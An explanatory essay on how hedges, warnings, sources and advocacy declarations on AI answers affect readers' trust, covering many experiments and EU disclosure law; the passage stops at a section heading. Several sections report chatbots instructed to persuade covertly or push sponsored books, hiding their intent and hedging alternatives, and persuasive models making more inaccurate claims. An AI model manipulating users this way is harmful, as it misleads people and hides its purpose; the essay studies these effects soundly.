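In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right, based on little more than the model's explanation. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

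In a comparison of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Participants' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising errors, so plain wording could have the same effect if it makes answers longer.

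In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. People's estimates followed the wording. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is what a targeted label should achieve, but the researchers selected these cases afterwards and did not test matched wording on new people.

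Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but not the answers they chose themselves on the multiple-choice questions. Most knew too little about the subject to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across these experiments, when participants departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A label such as "speculation" should therefore come with something the reader can use, such as a link to the city's travel survey.

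### Warnings, highlights and sources

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three ways of making people more careful with AI advice. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One version of the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another marked in red and pink the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A third argued for an answer without stating it, so readers had to work it out. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

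| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting acted much like the blanket warning in the worked example. People followed wrong advice 18 percentage points less often and right advice 14 points less often, though the second drop could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between right and wrong advice followed, which is odd because the reminder was the same on every answer. It may have prompted people to think again, but the result comes from two questions and did not recur when participants estimated the number of beans in a jar.

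Participants also judged their own choices poorly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they chose correctly.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, cites this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. But Bo and colleagues' participants did change their behaviour by following wrong advice less often, though they mostly did not get better at telling it from right advice.

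Sources have helped readers more than hedges have. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional assistant. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions give readers something specific to check, while a hedge only signals that they should check the answer.

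Readers still have to check claims themselves, even when an answer carries a warning. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which a health chatbot gave 477 people false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to check the claim, and some had to click it before continuing. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half did so when it was optional. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the compulsory button is the fairer test. Because the chatbot always gave false information, the experiment couldn't show whether checking would also have protected trust in true answers.

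Hedges may encourage people to check sources. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot in which people opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. The pilot had only six participants, so it is mainly a reason to run a larger study. It suggests that a hedge and a link might work better together than either does alone.

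### Choosing the words

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In a trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". Every published rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few judgements, chance could explain the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the one between 4% and 88%.

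The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people hard geography questions and only the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening expressed strong confidence, they relied on 66% of answers in English and 79% in Japanese. They also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese, where people use hedges routinely, so a hedge is a weaker sign of doubt.

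The researchers estimated the risk by multiplying these rates by the share of a model's confident answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, that share was 11.3% in English and 14.9% in Japanese. The estimated chance that a confident answer was wrong and someone relied on it was therefore about 7.5% in English (0.66 × 0.113) and 11.7% in Japanese (0.79 × 0.149). These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions, and multiplying them assumes that people accept wrong confident answers as readily as right ones. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese, but Japanese readers discounted its hedges. A company that translates the label "speculation" into another language would need to test it again on speakers of that language.

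Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely even more on answers with no expression of confidence than on confident ones. This strengthens the case for labelling every claim, because readers will probably treat an unlabelled claim as reliable.

Even a confidence percentage that a company has tested needs an explanation that prevents misreadings. A reader who sees "About 85 of every 100 answers with this rating turn out to be right" is unlikely to think that the chatbot has already checked that particular answer.

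### Where to put the label

The hedges that worked in Kim and colleagues' 2024 study came at the very start of the answer, where they were easy to notice. Earlier research on climate reports and newspaper labels also supports putting an explanation next to the words it explains. Augenstein and colleagues' interviewees preferred source details that opened within the conversation to a separate pop-up panel. They also wanted to see the relevant passage from the source so that they would not have to search the whole page for it.

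One interviewee proposed putting the doubtful parts of an answer in bold. In the bus answer, this would mark the traffic guess without casting doubt on the survey finding in the same sentence.

Bo and colleagues got poor results from highlighting improbable words, but marking doubtful claims is a different design and would need its own test. They coloured a word pink if the model had given it a probability below about 61%, and red if the probability was below about 37%. A word can be improbable because the model could have phrased the same point another way. If it was equally likely to write "buses", "coaches" or "public transport", each would have a low probability, even though the claim itself might have a high one.

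### Warnings on right answers

Many warnings will end up on right answers, however well a company words and places them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calculates that if a model with a 25% error rate withholds its least certain answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong, it also withholds more than half of its right answers. This happens because the model's confidence is an imperfect guide to which answers are right.

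Out of 100 answers, 75 would be right and 25 wrong. If the model withheld half of the right ones, it would show about 38 right answers and, at a 5% error rate, about two wrong ones. It would have withheld roughly 37 right answers to stop 23 wrong ones. A company could show these 60 answers with a warning instead, so that readers could check them. But most of the warnings would be on right answers, and readers who noticed might start to ignore the warnings. Bo and colleagues raise the same concern about their reminder, which people saw only a few times.

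With fewer warnings, readers would take each one more seriously, but they would also see more errors without a warning. The better choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Making 37 unnecessary checks is worthwhile to catch 23 wrong doses of labetalol, but most people would rather risk overwatering a snake plant than make that many checks.

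## Declaring that an answer is meant to persuade

Some people would drop most genre labels and keep only "advocacy". They argue that ordinary wording can show whether a claim is a finding or a guess, and that readers can look up claims they doubt. However, readers can't look up the purpose of an answer. Suppose a bus operator instructs its chatbot to win support for free fares. Everything the chatbot writes may be true, but residents would still want to know about the instruction because it explains why the chatbot chose those facts.

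Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) argue in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that covert influence is morally objectionable because someone is concealing its purpose. Declaring persuasive intent would also be practical. Few answers would need a declaration, because OpenAI, for example, already forbids its models to push an agenda of their own. A company also knows whether it has instructed its chatbot to persuade, so the declaration wouldn't depend on a model's unreliable judgement of its own evidence.

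However, declaring a purpose doesn't fix every fault. A campaigner who admits to campaigning can still mislead or frighten people. Someone can write a one-sided review sincerely, and a model that picked up its slant in training has no instruction to disclose. A declaration therefore suits deliberate persuasion best, and its usefulness depends on how people react to it.

### Persuasion knowledge

*Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as people's understanding of common marketing tactics and their assumptions about marketers' goals. In the 1994 model by Friestad and Wright that introduced the idea, people who recognise an attempt to persuade them can use this knowledge to decide how to respond. For example, a reader may take a blogger's praise for running shoes as friendly advice. After learning that the manufacturer paid for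 the post, the reader may discount the praise, look for flaws in it, or decide that the shoes deserve it anyway.

Recognising an advertisement is different from understanding that it aims to change your mind. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on notices attached to sponsored blog posts, product placements and similar material. The notices improved understanding of the persuasive intent (a correlation of 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and slightly worsened opinions of the brand (−0.11). In a statistical model of how the notices affected those opinions, people who understood the intent tended to think less of the brand (−0.33), while recognising the advertisement made almost no difference (−0.02).

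If chatbots work the same way, a notice should state the conversation's purpose as well as its source. But advertising research is only a rough guide. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), another meta-analysis, found that the effects of persuasion knowledge vary considerably between studies.

### Why readers miss advocacy

People can use their persuasion knowledge only if they notice the persuasion. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". With the search engine, which listed sponsored books first, 22% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61% did, and only 22% of that chatbot's users reported noticing any bias. When the researchers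 also told the chatbot to hide its intent, 41% chose a sponsored book and 15% reported noticing bias.

The chatbots often promoted sponsored books by playing down the alternatives. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than an unsponsored one, and attached caveats to the unsponsored ones. Of the 11 tactics Salvi and colleagues measured, these caveats were the strongest predictor that someone would choose a sponsored book. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that the caveats caused the choices. Still, it shows that an assistant can argue for a side by using hedges, which readers tend to take as a sign of honesty.

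### Facts as a means of persuasion

Political persuasion can be even harder to recognise, because the most persuasive chatbots sound well informed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts and evidence.

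The facts strategy worked best, raising agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the participant's personal information added less than one point.

Hackenburg's team then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all conditions, and 75% among models whose developers did the final training. These percentages describe variation between conditions, not how much of a person's change of mind came from facts.

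Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. By the researchers' measure, 81% of all claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% under the facts strategy and 78% under the others. The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

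A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with professional persuaders and elite competitive debaters. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and they remained behind even after coaching. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to a human's message length and writing speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

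Participants in the follow-up could barely tell when the facts were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up".

An AI conversation meant to persuade looks much like evidence synthesis, because it is full of facts and cites studies. The best evidence of its purpose is the instruction given to the AI, which the reader never sees.

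### An experiment with three disclosures

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested what happens when readers see the instruction. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults each rated one of 60 policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI about it for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, followed the facts strategy from the 2025 experiments and an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

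The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first saw an ordinary chat window. The second first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was an AI chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with more text, including the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The added text named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and disclosed that it had been told to conceal its goal. The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in.

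| | No disclosure | AI identity only | AI identity, intent and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift towards the policy | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Knew they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The identity notice had no detectable effect on persuasion. The half-point gap in the table shrinks to 0.06 points once the analysis adjusts for people's starting views and the issue they discussed.

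A small difference could still be misleading, because an experiment with too few people can easily miss a real effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Before collecting the data, they set the limit for such an effect at 3.7 points in either direction. The results were compatible with anything from a reduction of 2.0 points to an increase of 2.1. That whole range is within the limit, so they could conclude that any effect of the notice was small, which is a stronger result than failing to find an effect.

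Also disclosing the chatbot's intent and instructions reduced the shift by about 6.8 points. People who saw this disclosure were more aware that the chatbot had tried to influence them. They looked harder for flaws in its arguments and rated it as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. After the two compulsory rounds, they stayed in the chat slightly longer than people who had seen no disclosure. Only 79% recalled the intent disclosure afterwards. Among people who took it in, the estimated reduction was about 8.6 points.

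### Why the identity notice changed nothing

The simplest explanation is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. Almost everyone in the group without a notice realised this, and 30% of them falsely remembered seeing an AI label.

An earlier experiment suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

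Without a label, 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label therefore gave most readers new information, and nearly all of them believed it. But it made no significant difference to how far they changed their minds. The average shift across all three groups was 9.7 points. Compared with no label, the AI label probably changed the shift by between −1.7 and +2.0 points, a range about as narrow as in the chatbot experiment.

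So people discounted the argument when they learned what the speaker wanted, but not when they learned that the speaker was an AI. That is understandable, since an AI can summarise evidence fairly and a person can run a covert campaign. Disclosing that a speaker is an AI may still help in other ways, such as protecting people from someone who uses AI to impersonate a relative, but neither experiment tested that.

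### How far the result reaches

Halving persuasion is a large effect for a notice, but this notice was unusually strong. It disclosed the goal, method and position, along with the instruction to keep the goal secret, so nobody can tell which part caused the effect. People may have reacted mostly to the secrecy. A chatbot that is open about its purpose would have no such instruction to disclose, so a plain line such as "This answer argues for free buses" might have a much weaker effect.

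People also had to keep the card on screen for at least ten seconds, far longer than most would spend on a notice in an app. The researchers chose policies on which AI had been persuasive before, because a disclosure can't reduce persuasion that doesn't happen. Within this set, the reduction was similar for the more and less persuadable halves, at 7.6 and 6.2 points. The experiment covered only one model and one style of argument, and the researchers measured opinions right after the chat. In the 2026 study of debaters and AI, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, so the effect of a disclosure might also shrink over time.

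The notice may also become less effective as people get used to it. Eisend and colleagues found that sponsorship notices damaged opinions of brands less in more recent studies. People may have stopped reacting to the notices, though other changes over those years might also explain the smaller effect.

Other warnings have had less effect. Salvi and colleagues told one group of book buyers that the chatbot would promote some products, and put a "Sponsored" label on those books. In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% in the group without the warning. The difference was not statistically significant, but the standard errors are consistent with a reduction of up to about 12 percentage points. The two groups also took part about two weeks apart.

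In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people political advertisements that matched their personality. Some appeared behind a pop-up warning that the style seemed tailored to appeal to the reader. In three studies, the warning had no meaningful effect on how persuasive people found the advertisements.

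The content of the warnings may explain the different results. Carrella's pop-up described a technique, and Salvi's label marked a product. Only Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card stated the opinion the speaker wanted the reader to adopt, giving the reader a specific conclusion to argue against. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but it is a good reason to include the conclusion in any declaration of advocacy.

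### When the argument is sound

The drop from 12.6 points to 6.3 is not necessarily a success. The fact-checking procedure rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so people were mostly resisting accurate information. If free buses were a good idea, the disclosure would have made residents slower to accept it.

Accurate facts can still give a one-sided picture, so the best comparison is with the opinion people would reach after hearing both sides. If a fair account of the evidence would move the average resident 3 points towards free buses, the disclosure would bring opinions much closer to that result, because the 6.3-point shift with the disclosure is nearer to 3 than the 12.6-point shift without it. If a fair account would move people by 11 points, the disclosure would leave them further away. The break-even point is about 9.5 points. The experiment had no group that heard a balanced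 account, so it can't show whether a fair account of the real policies would move people by more or less than that.

People who see a hidden purpose as wrong in itself think residents are entitled to know that someone is trying to change their minds, even if they would have been right to agree. Salvi's experiment offers this view some support. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. They then learned about the promotion and could choose again. In the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. The purpose of the advice therefore mattered to some people's decisions, although most who had kept their book did not change their minds.

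A declaration can also disadvantage honest campaigns. People who saw the intent disclosure considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and more strongly favoured penalising it. A health agency that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might therefore persuade fewer people and lose some goodwill, while a rival that didn't declare its intent would avoid both effects. Because a voluntary label puts whoever uses it at a disadvantage, there is a strong argument for making the declaration compulsory for everyone.

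### Persuasion on request

A resident who asks for the best case against free buses already knows that the answer is advocacy, so saying so matters only if the resident posts it on the neighbourhood forum.

The forum's readers may not need a label even then. If the resident opposes free buses and posts the essay under their own name, readers can see who is arguing and for what, as with any letter to a newspaper. They may need one if the resident wanted the essay only as debating practice, or posts it as a neutral summary. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) points out that readers routinely infer a writer's beliefs from a text, so they would probably take the essay as the resident's own view. The resident, rather than the assistant, should then make the declaration, because only the resident knows why they are posting the essay. The assistant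 could help by stating the purpose in the first sentence, for example "This is the case against free buses".

The user may also not know that an answer is meant to persuade. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed the opinions these people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. They had asked only for help with wording, and anyone who read their posts would have taken the assistant's slant for the writer's own opinion. A declaration would have to reach the writer before they wrote the post, because readers can't trace the slant back to the assistant.

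### What EU law requires

The European Union has separate disclosure rules for AI and political advertising. Article 50 of the AI Act covers AI and has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say the article aims to reduce risks including deception, manipulation and fraud. Regulation (EU) 2024/900 covers political advertising and has applied in full since October 2025. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, it requires a clear label on political advertisements, along with information such as who paid and how much.

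| | AI Act, Article 50 | Political advertising regulation |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Use of AI | Political advertising |
| What people learn | That they are dealing with an AI, or that a text is AI-generated | That it is a political advertisement, who paid, the cost and any targeting |
| What they don't learn | What the AI is trying to achieve | Whether an AI wrote it |

Under Article 50, the bus operator's chatbot would have to be identifiable as an AI, unless this was already obvious. The law firm William Fry notes that the Commission interprets this exception narrowly. The duty to identify the chatbot would not require the operator to mention its campaign for free fares.

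Article 50 also covers AI-generated text that an organisation publishes to inform people about matters of public interest. The publisher must disclose that an AI wrote the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign group could therefore publish an AI-written article on free buses without disclosing this, if an editor had checked it and the group took editorial responsibility. The resident who posts an essay on a forum would normally not have to disclose AI use either, because these rules exclude personal, non-professional use.

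The rules on political advertising come closer to declaring advocacy, since the label and the sponsor's name both suggest a purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that these rules don't cover AI chatbots but recommend applying the same logic to them. They would keep the AI notice and add the chatbot's intent and instructions. For the bus operator, a short version might read, "This AI chatbot works for your bus company, which has told it to win your support for free fares."

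A company could still write a misleading declaration, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want declarations to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the declaration with the chatbot's instructions. That would catch a company that told its chatbot to persuade and didn't declare it, but not one that gave the chatbot neutral instructions and only favourable studies to search, so the auditor would need to inspect the studies too.

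## How labels can be used to avoid scrutiny

A writer can use labels to avoid criticism by calling a bold claim speculation, putting a modest note above an aggressive essay, or hedging so heavily that no result could prove the claim wrong. Each label may be accurate, so this is harder to catch than a company hiding its purpose, which an auditor can detect by reading the chatbot's instructions. Even labels applied in good faith can do harm, because they may make unlabelled claims look more reliable or make speakers feel free to exaggerate.

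### A bold claim labelled as speculation

In February 2026, Citrini Research, a firm that writes about the economy for investors, and Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI has replaced so many office workers that US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen by 38%. The essay began with a clear label: "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction."

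The essay appeared on a Sunday, and the next day the S&P 500 fell by 1% and the Dow Jones by 1.7%. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* blamed the essay for a sharp fall in technology shares, though it also mentioned worries about trade and new AI tools. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that the essay may have "partly caused" the dip. Nobody can tell from one day's prices how much of the fall the essay caused. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compares the reaction to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened thousands of listeners despite occasional notices that it was a drama.

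Readers may take in a claim even when they know they shouldn't rely on it. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which 112 students saw a suggested figure 50% above or below the true one before answering questions such as how many people live in the United States. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. The students' answers followed the suggestions, and the warnings had no significant effect. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and absorbing a number is different from accepting an argument. Still, it is a reason to keep precise figures out of speculation. A resident who reads "This is speculation, but free buses could cut traffic by 40%" may remember the 40% and forget that it was speculation.

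The "scenario" label also gives defenders an easy answer to critics. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, rebutted Citrini's essay by pointing out that job adverts for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year. A defender could reply that a story about 2028 makes no claim about jobs in 2026. *When Skynet Writes a Substack*, a post on the blog of the investment firm RCM Alternatives, quotes the label to argue that Citrini and Citadel disagree less than they seem to.

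But the label only answers the objection that the events may never happen. People who publish a scenario are still claiming that it is possible and that what they say about the present is true. According to Lichtenberg, Citrini described software and consulting jobs as already collapsing, which can be checked against the job adverts. Citadel also questioned whether the scenario was possible, arguing that replacing office workers on this scale would require so much computing power that its price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. It added that demand could collapse as described only if the owners of AI spent none of their profits. Both arguments would matter just as much if Citrini had given its scenario a probability of 5%.

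### Candour that earns trust

The journalist Ezra Klein worries that a modest label may make readers trust an author more. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Klein on journalism* (2021), he said that Scott Alexander, of the blog Slate Star Codex, sometimes puts "epistemic status, 60%" above "5,000 words of super aggressive argumentation". Klein asked whether such a note makes readers careful or leads them to decide that someone so self-critical must be right. He added that many writers do this, and that percentages pulled "out of thin air" can make a claim sound more convincing.

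Some evidence supports this concern. Cain cites research in which managers who disclosed bad news about future earnings gained credibility, at least for a while. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, suggest that people may take an adviser's admission of a conflict of interest as a sign of honesty. In their experiment, people discounted the advice more when the adviser also had to say that the law required the admission, as one would expect if people give credit only for voluntary candour.

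However, in Kim and colleagues' experiments on AI answers, people relied less on an answer that began "I'm not sure, but". Those answers were short, so the hedge affected how people read most of the text. In Klein's example, thousands of confident words follow the note. Hedges may well make readers careful when the answer is short and trusting when a long, confident text follows.

Taha and Petrocelli's result suggests that an AI company could tell users its software adds a confidence note to every answer, so that they don't mistake the note for a sign of the assistant's good character. Readers of an essay can compare its confidence note with the text. An author who is 60% sure thinks there is a 40% chance of being wrong, and should be able to say what would make the argument fail. If the note says "I'm 60% sure, and I'd change my mind if most drivers lived near a bus stop," readers can check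 where drivers live. If the essay never explains how it could be wrong, the note probably helps the author's image more than it helps the reader.

A writer could defend the aggressive style by showing that notes such as "60%" have been well calibrated in the past. But this doesn't fully answer Klein's objection, which is about how readers react to each essay, because they could still finish every one feeling 90% sure.

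### Advocacy presented as evidence synthesis

Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 stock analysts who followed it still rated its shares "Buy" or "Strong Buy", according to Cain. Many analysts worked for banks that wanted business from the companies they rated, and Enron had paid investment banks $323 million in underwriting fees between 1986 and 2001. Yet an investor would naturally take such a rating as a summary of the evidence about a company.

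Stock analysts issued about 6 "Buy" ratings for every "Sell" rating in the early 1990s, and about 50 for every "Sell" by the end of the decade. At that ratio, an investor learns very little from seeing a "Buy" rating. Even a careful reader couldn't detect this imbalance from a single report. The same could be true of AI answers. Suppose a bus operator's chatbot gives 200 answers about fares, labels them all "evidence synthesis", and favours free buses in every one. If independent reviews are divided, the pattern is a good reason to suspect a slant, even if each answer cites real studies.

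The people applying the label may believe it. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that conflicts of interest mostly cause bias that people don't notice, and that even many of the analysts who recommended Enron plausibly believed their own advice. A doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely ask what is best for the patient but, when the evidence is unclear, can easily settle on the drug that also benefits the doctor.

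Critics therefore do better to show which studies a text leaves out, as Leng did with the heart-disease reviews, than to accuse its author of advocacy and end up arguing about motives.

### Hedging that no result can contradict

An assistant could tell the resident, "Free buses may change how some people travel, although the effects could vary." Ridership could double, stay the same or fall without proving this wrong, so the cautious-sounding answer doesn't help the resident decide. This is why Forethought would penalise hedges that hide what a model is claiming.

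Authors can also say how someone could test their claim. When Raemon proposed that LessWrong authors report their effort, the commenter Lumifer suggested a "Falsifiability Status" instead, running from "trivial", for claims almost anyone could test in a few minutes, through "difficult", for those that need professionals with a budget, to "never". "Ridership will rise by at least 10% in the first year" would rate as fairly easy to test, since the bus company counts its passengers. The vague sentence would have to be marked "never", so readers would know that it makes no real claim.

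A related debate is whether Claude, Anthropic's model, sometimes displays uncertainty because of its training rather than its assessment of the question. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* compares how models answer the question "Do you think you are conscious?" Claude Opus 4.5 replied at length and concluded "I honestly don't know", while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro said they weren't. The essay considers two explanations for Claude's answer, either of which could produce the same wording. Training may have rewarded expressions of uncertainty and penalised confident claims. Alternatively, Claude may have considered Anthropic's reasons for being uncertain and agreed with them while free to disagree.

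Anthropic's statements support at least part of the first explanation. Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at the company, told an interviewer that it currently aims for Claude to respond with uncertainty, and that Claude's training overwhelmingly shapes such answers. Anthropic also traced the hedges of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, back to its training data and often found material about uncertainty over AI consciousness. The company called the model's attraction to the topic excessive and "in some cases overly performative", and wrote that it would like to avoid directly training the model to make such assertions.

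A trained hedge can still be correct, just as a pupil who repeats a teacher's claim that a question is open may be right. Fish said that Anthropic aims to reflect its own genuine uncertainty, and would also want to reflect any independent view Claude had. But if the hedge comes from training on the topic, users learn Anthropic's view from it and get no extra evidence from Claude.

No one can score answers about AI consciousness, because there is no agreed right answer to compare them with. But researchers could collect Claude's answers to ordinary questions and check whether it is wrong more often when it calls itself "genuinely uncertain" than when it doesn't. If it isn't, readers can't use the phrase to judge how reliable an answer is. The essay reports that the same kind of hedging appears in unrelated conversations, so there should be plenty of answers to test.

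### Credit for claims without a label

Labelling doubtful claims can make readers trust unlabelled claims more. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this by asking 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false news headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time.

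The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of the headlines that carried it by about 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The perceived accuracy of headlines without a warning rose by about 0.011, whether they were true or false. Both effects are small. Among participants asked what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

Based on these figures, putting warnings on only some false headlines could increase total belief in false headlines. Suppose fact-checkers put warnings on 10 of 100 false headlines. Belief would fall by 10 × 0.032 = 0.32 for those and rise by 90 × 0.011 = 0.99 for the others. The warnings would reduce total belief only if they covered more than about a quarter of the false headlines. This assumes that the two effects stay the same size however many headlines carry warnings, which is unlikely because readers who rarely see a warning have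 less reason to think that someone has checked the rest.

In a second experiment, 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing each headline on social media. The warning was now a red "FALSE" stamp, and the researchers explained how they had assigned it. They also tried adding a "TRUE" stamp to most of the true headlines.

| | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | Both stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
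| False headline with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | Less than with no stamps |
| True headline without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | Less than with no stamps |
| True headline with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |

Readers who trusted unstamped headlines more were reasoning sensibly. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, each person saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, and 12 of the false ones had a stamp. Of the 20 without a stamp, 16 were true, so a missing stamp raised the chance of truth from 50% to 80%. But this reasoning also led readers to trust the four unstamped false headlines more. Adding "TRUE" stamps solved the problem, because readers then knew that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines.

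Labels that show how something was made can have a similar effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,354 people in the US and EU saw social media posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Adding the label "AI-Generated" made people slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images. But they also became less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. People used the labels, which described only the images, to judge the claims, and overall they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

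An assistant that labels only its speculation could make its advocacy more convincing. If an answer labels a guess about traffic "Speculation", a resident may assume that the unlabelled sentence urging the council to scrap fares has been checked. The assistant could avoid this by labelling all three kinds of claim, or by adding "We haven't checked the other claims in this answer". Adding the notice is less work, but people might overlook it unless it appears right beside those claims.

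### Disclosure that frees the speaker to exaggerate

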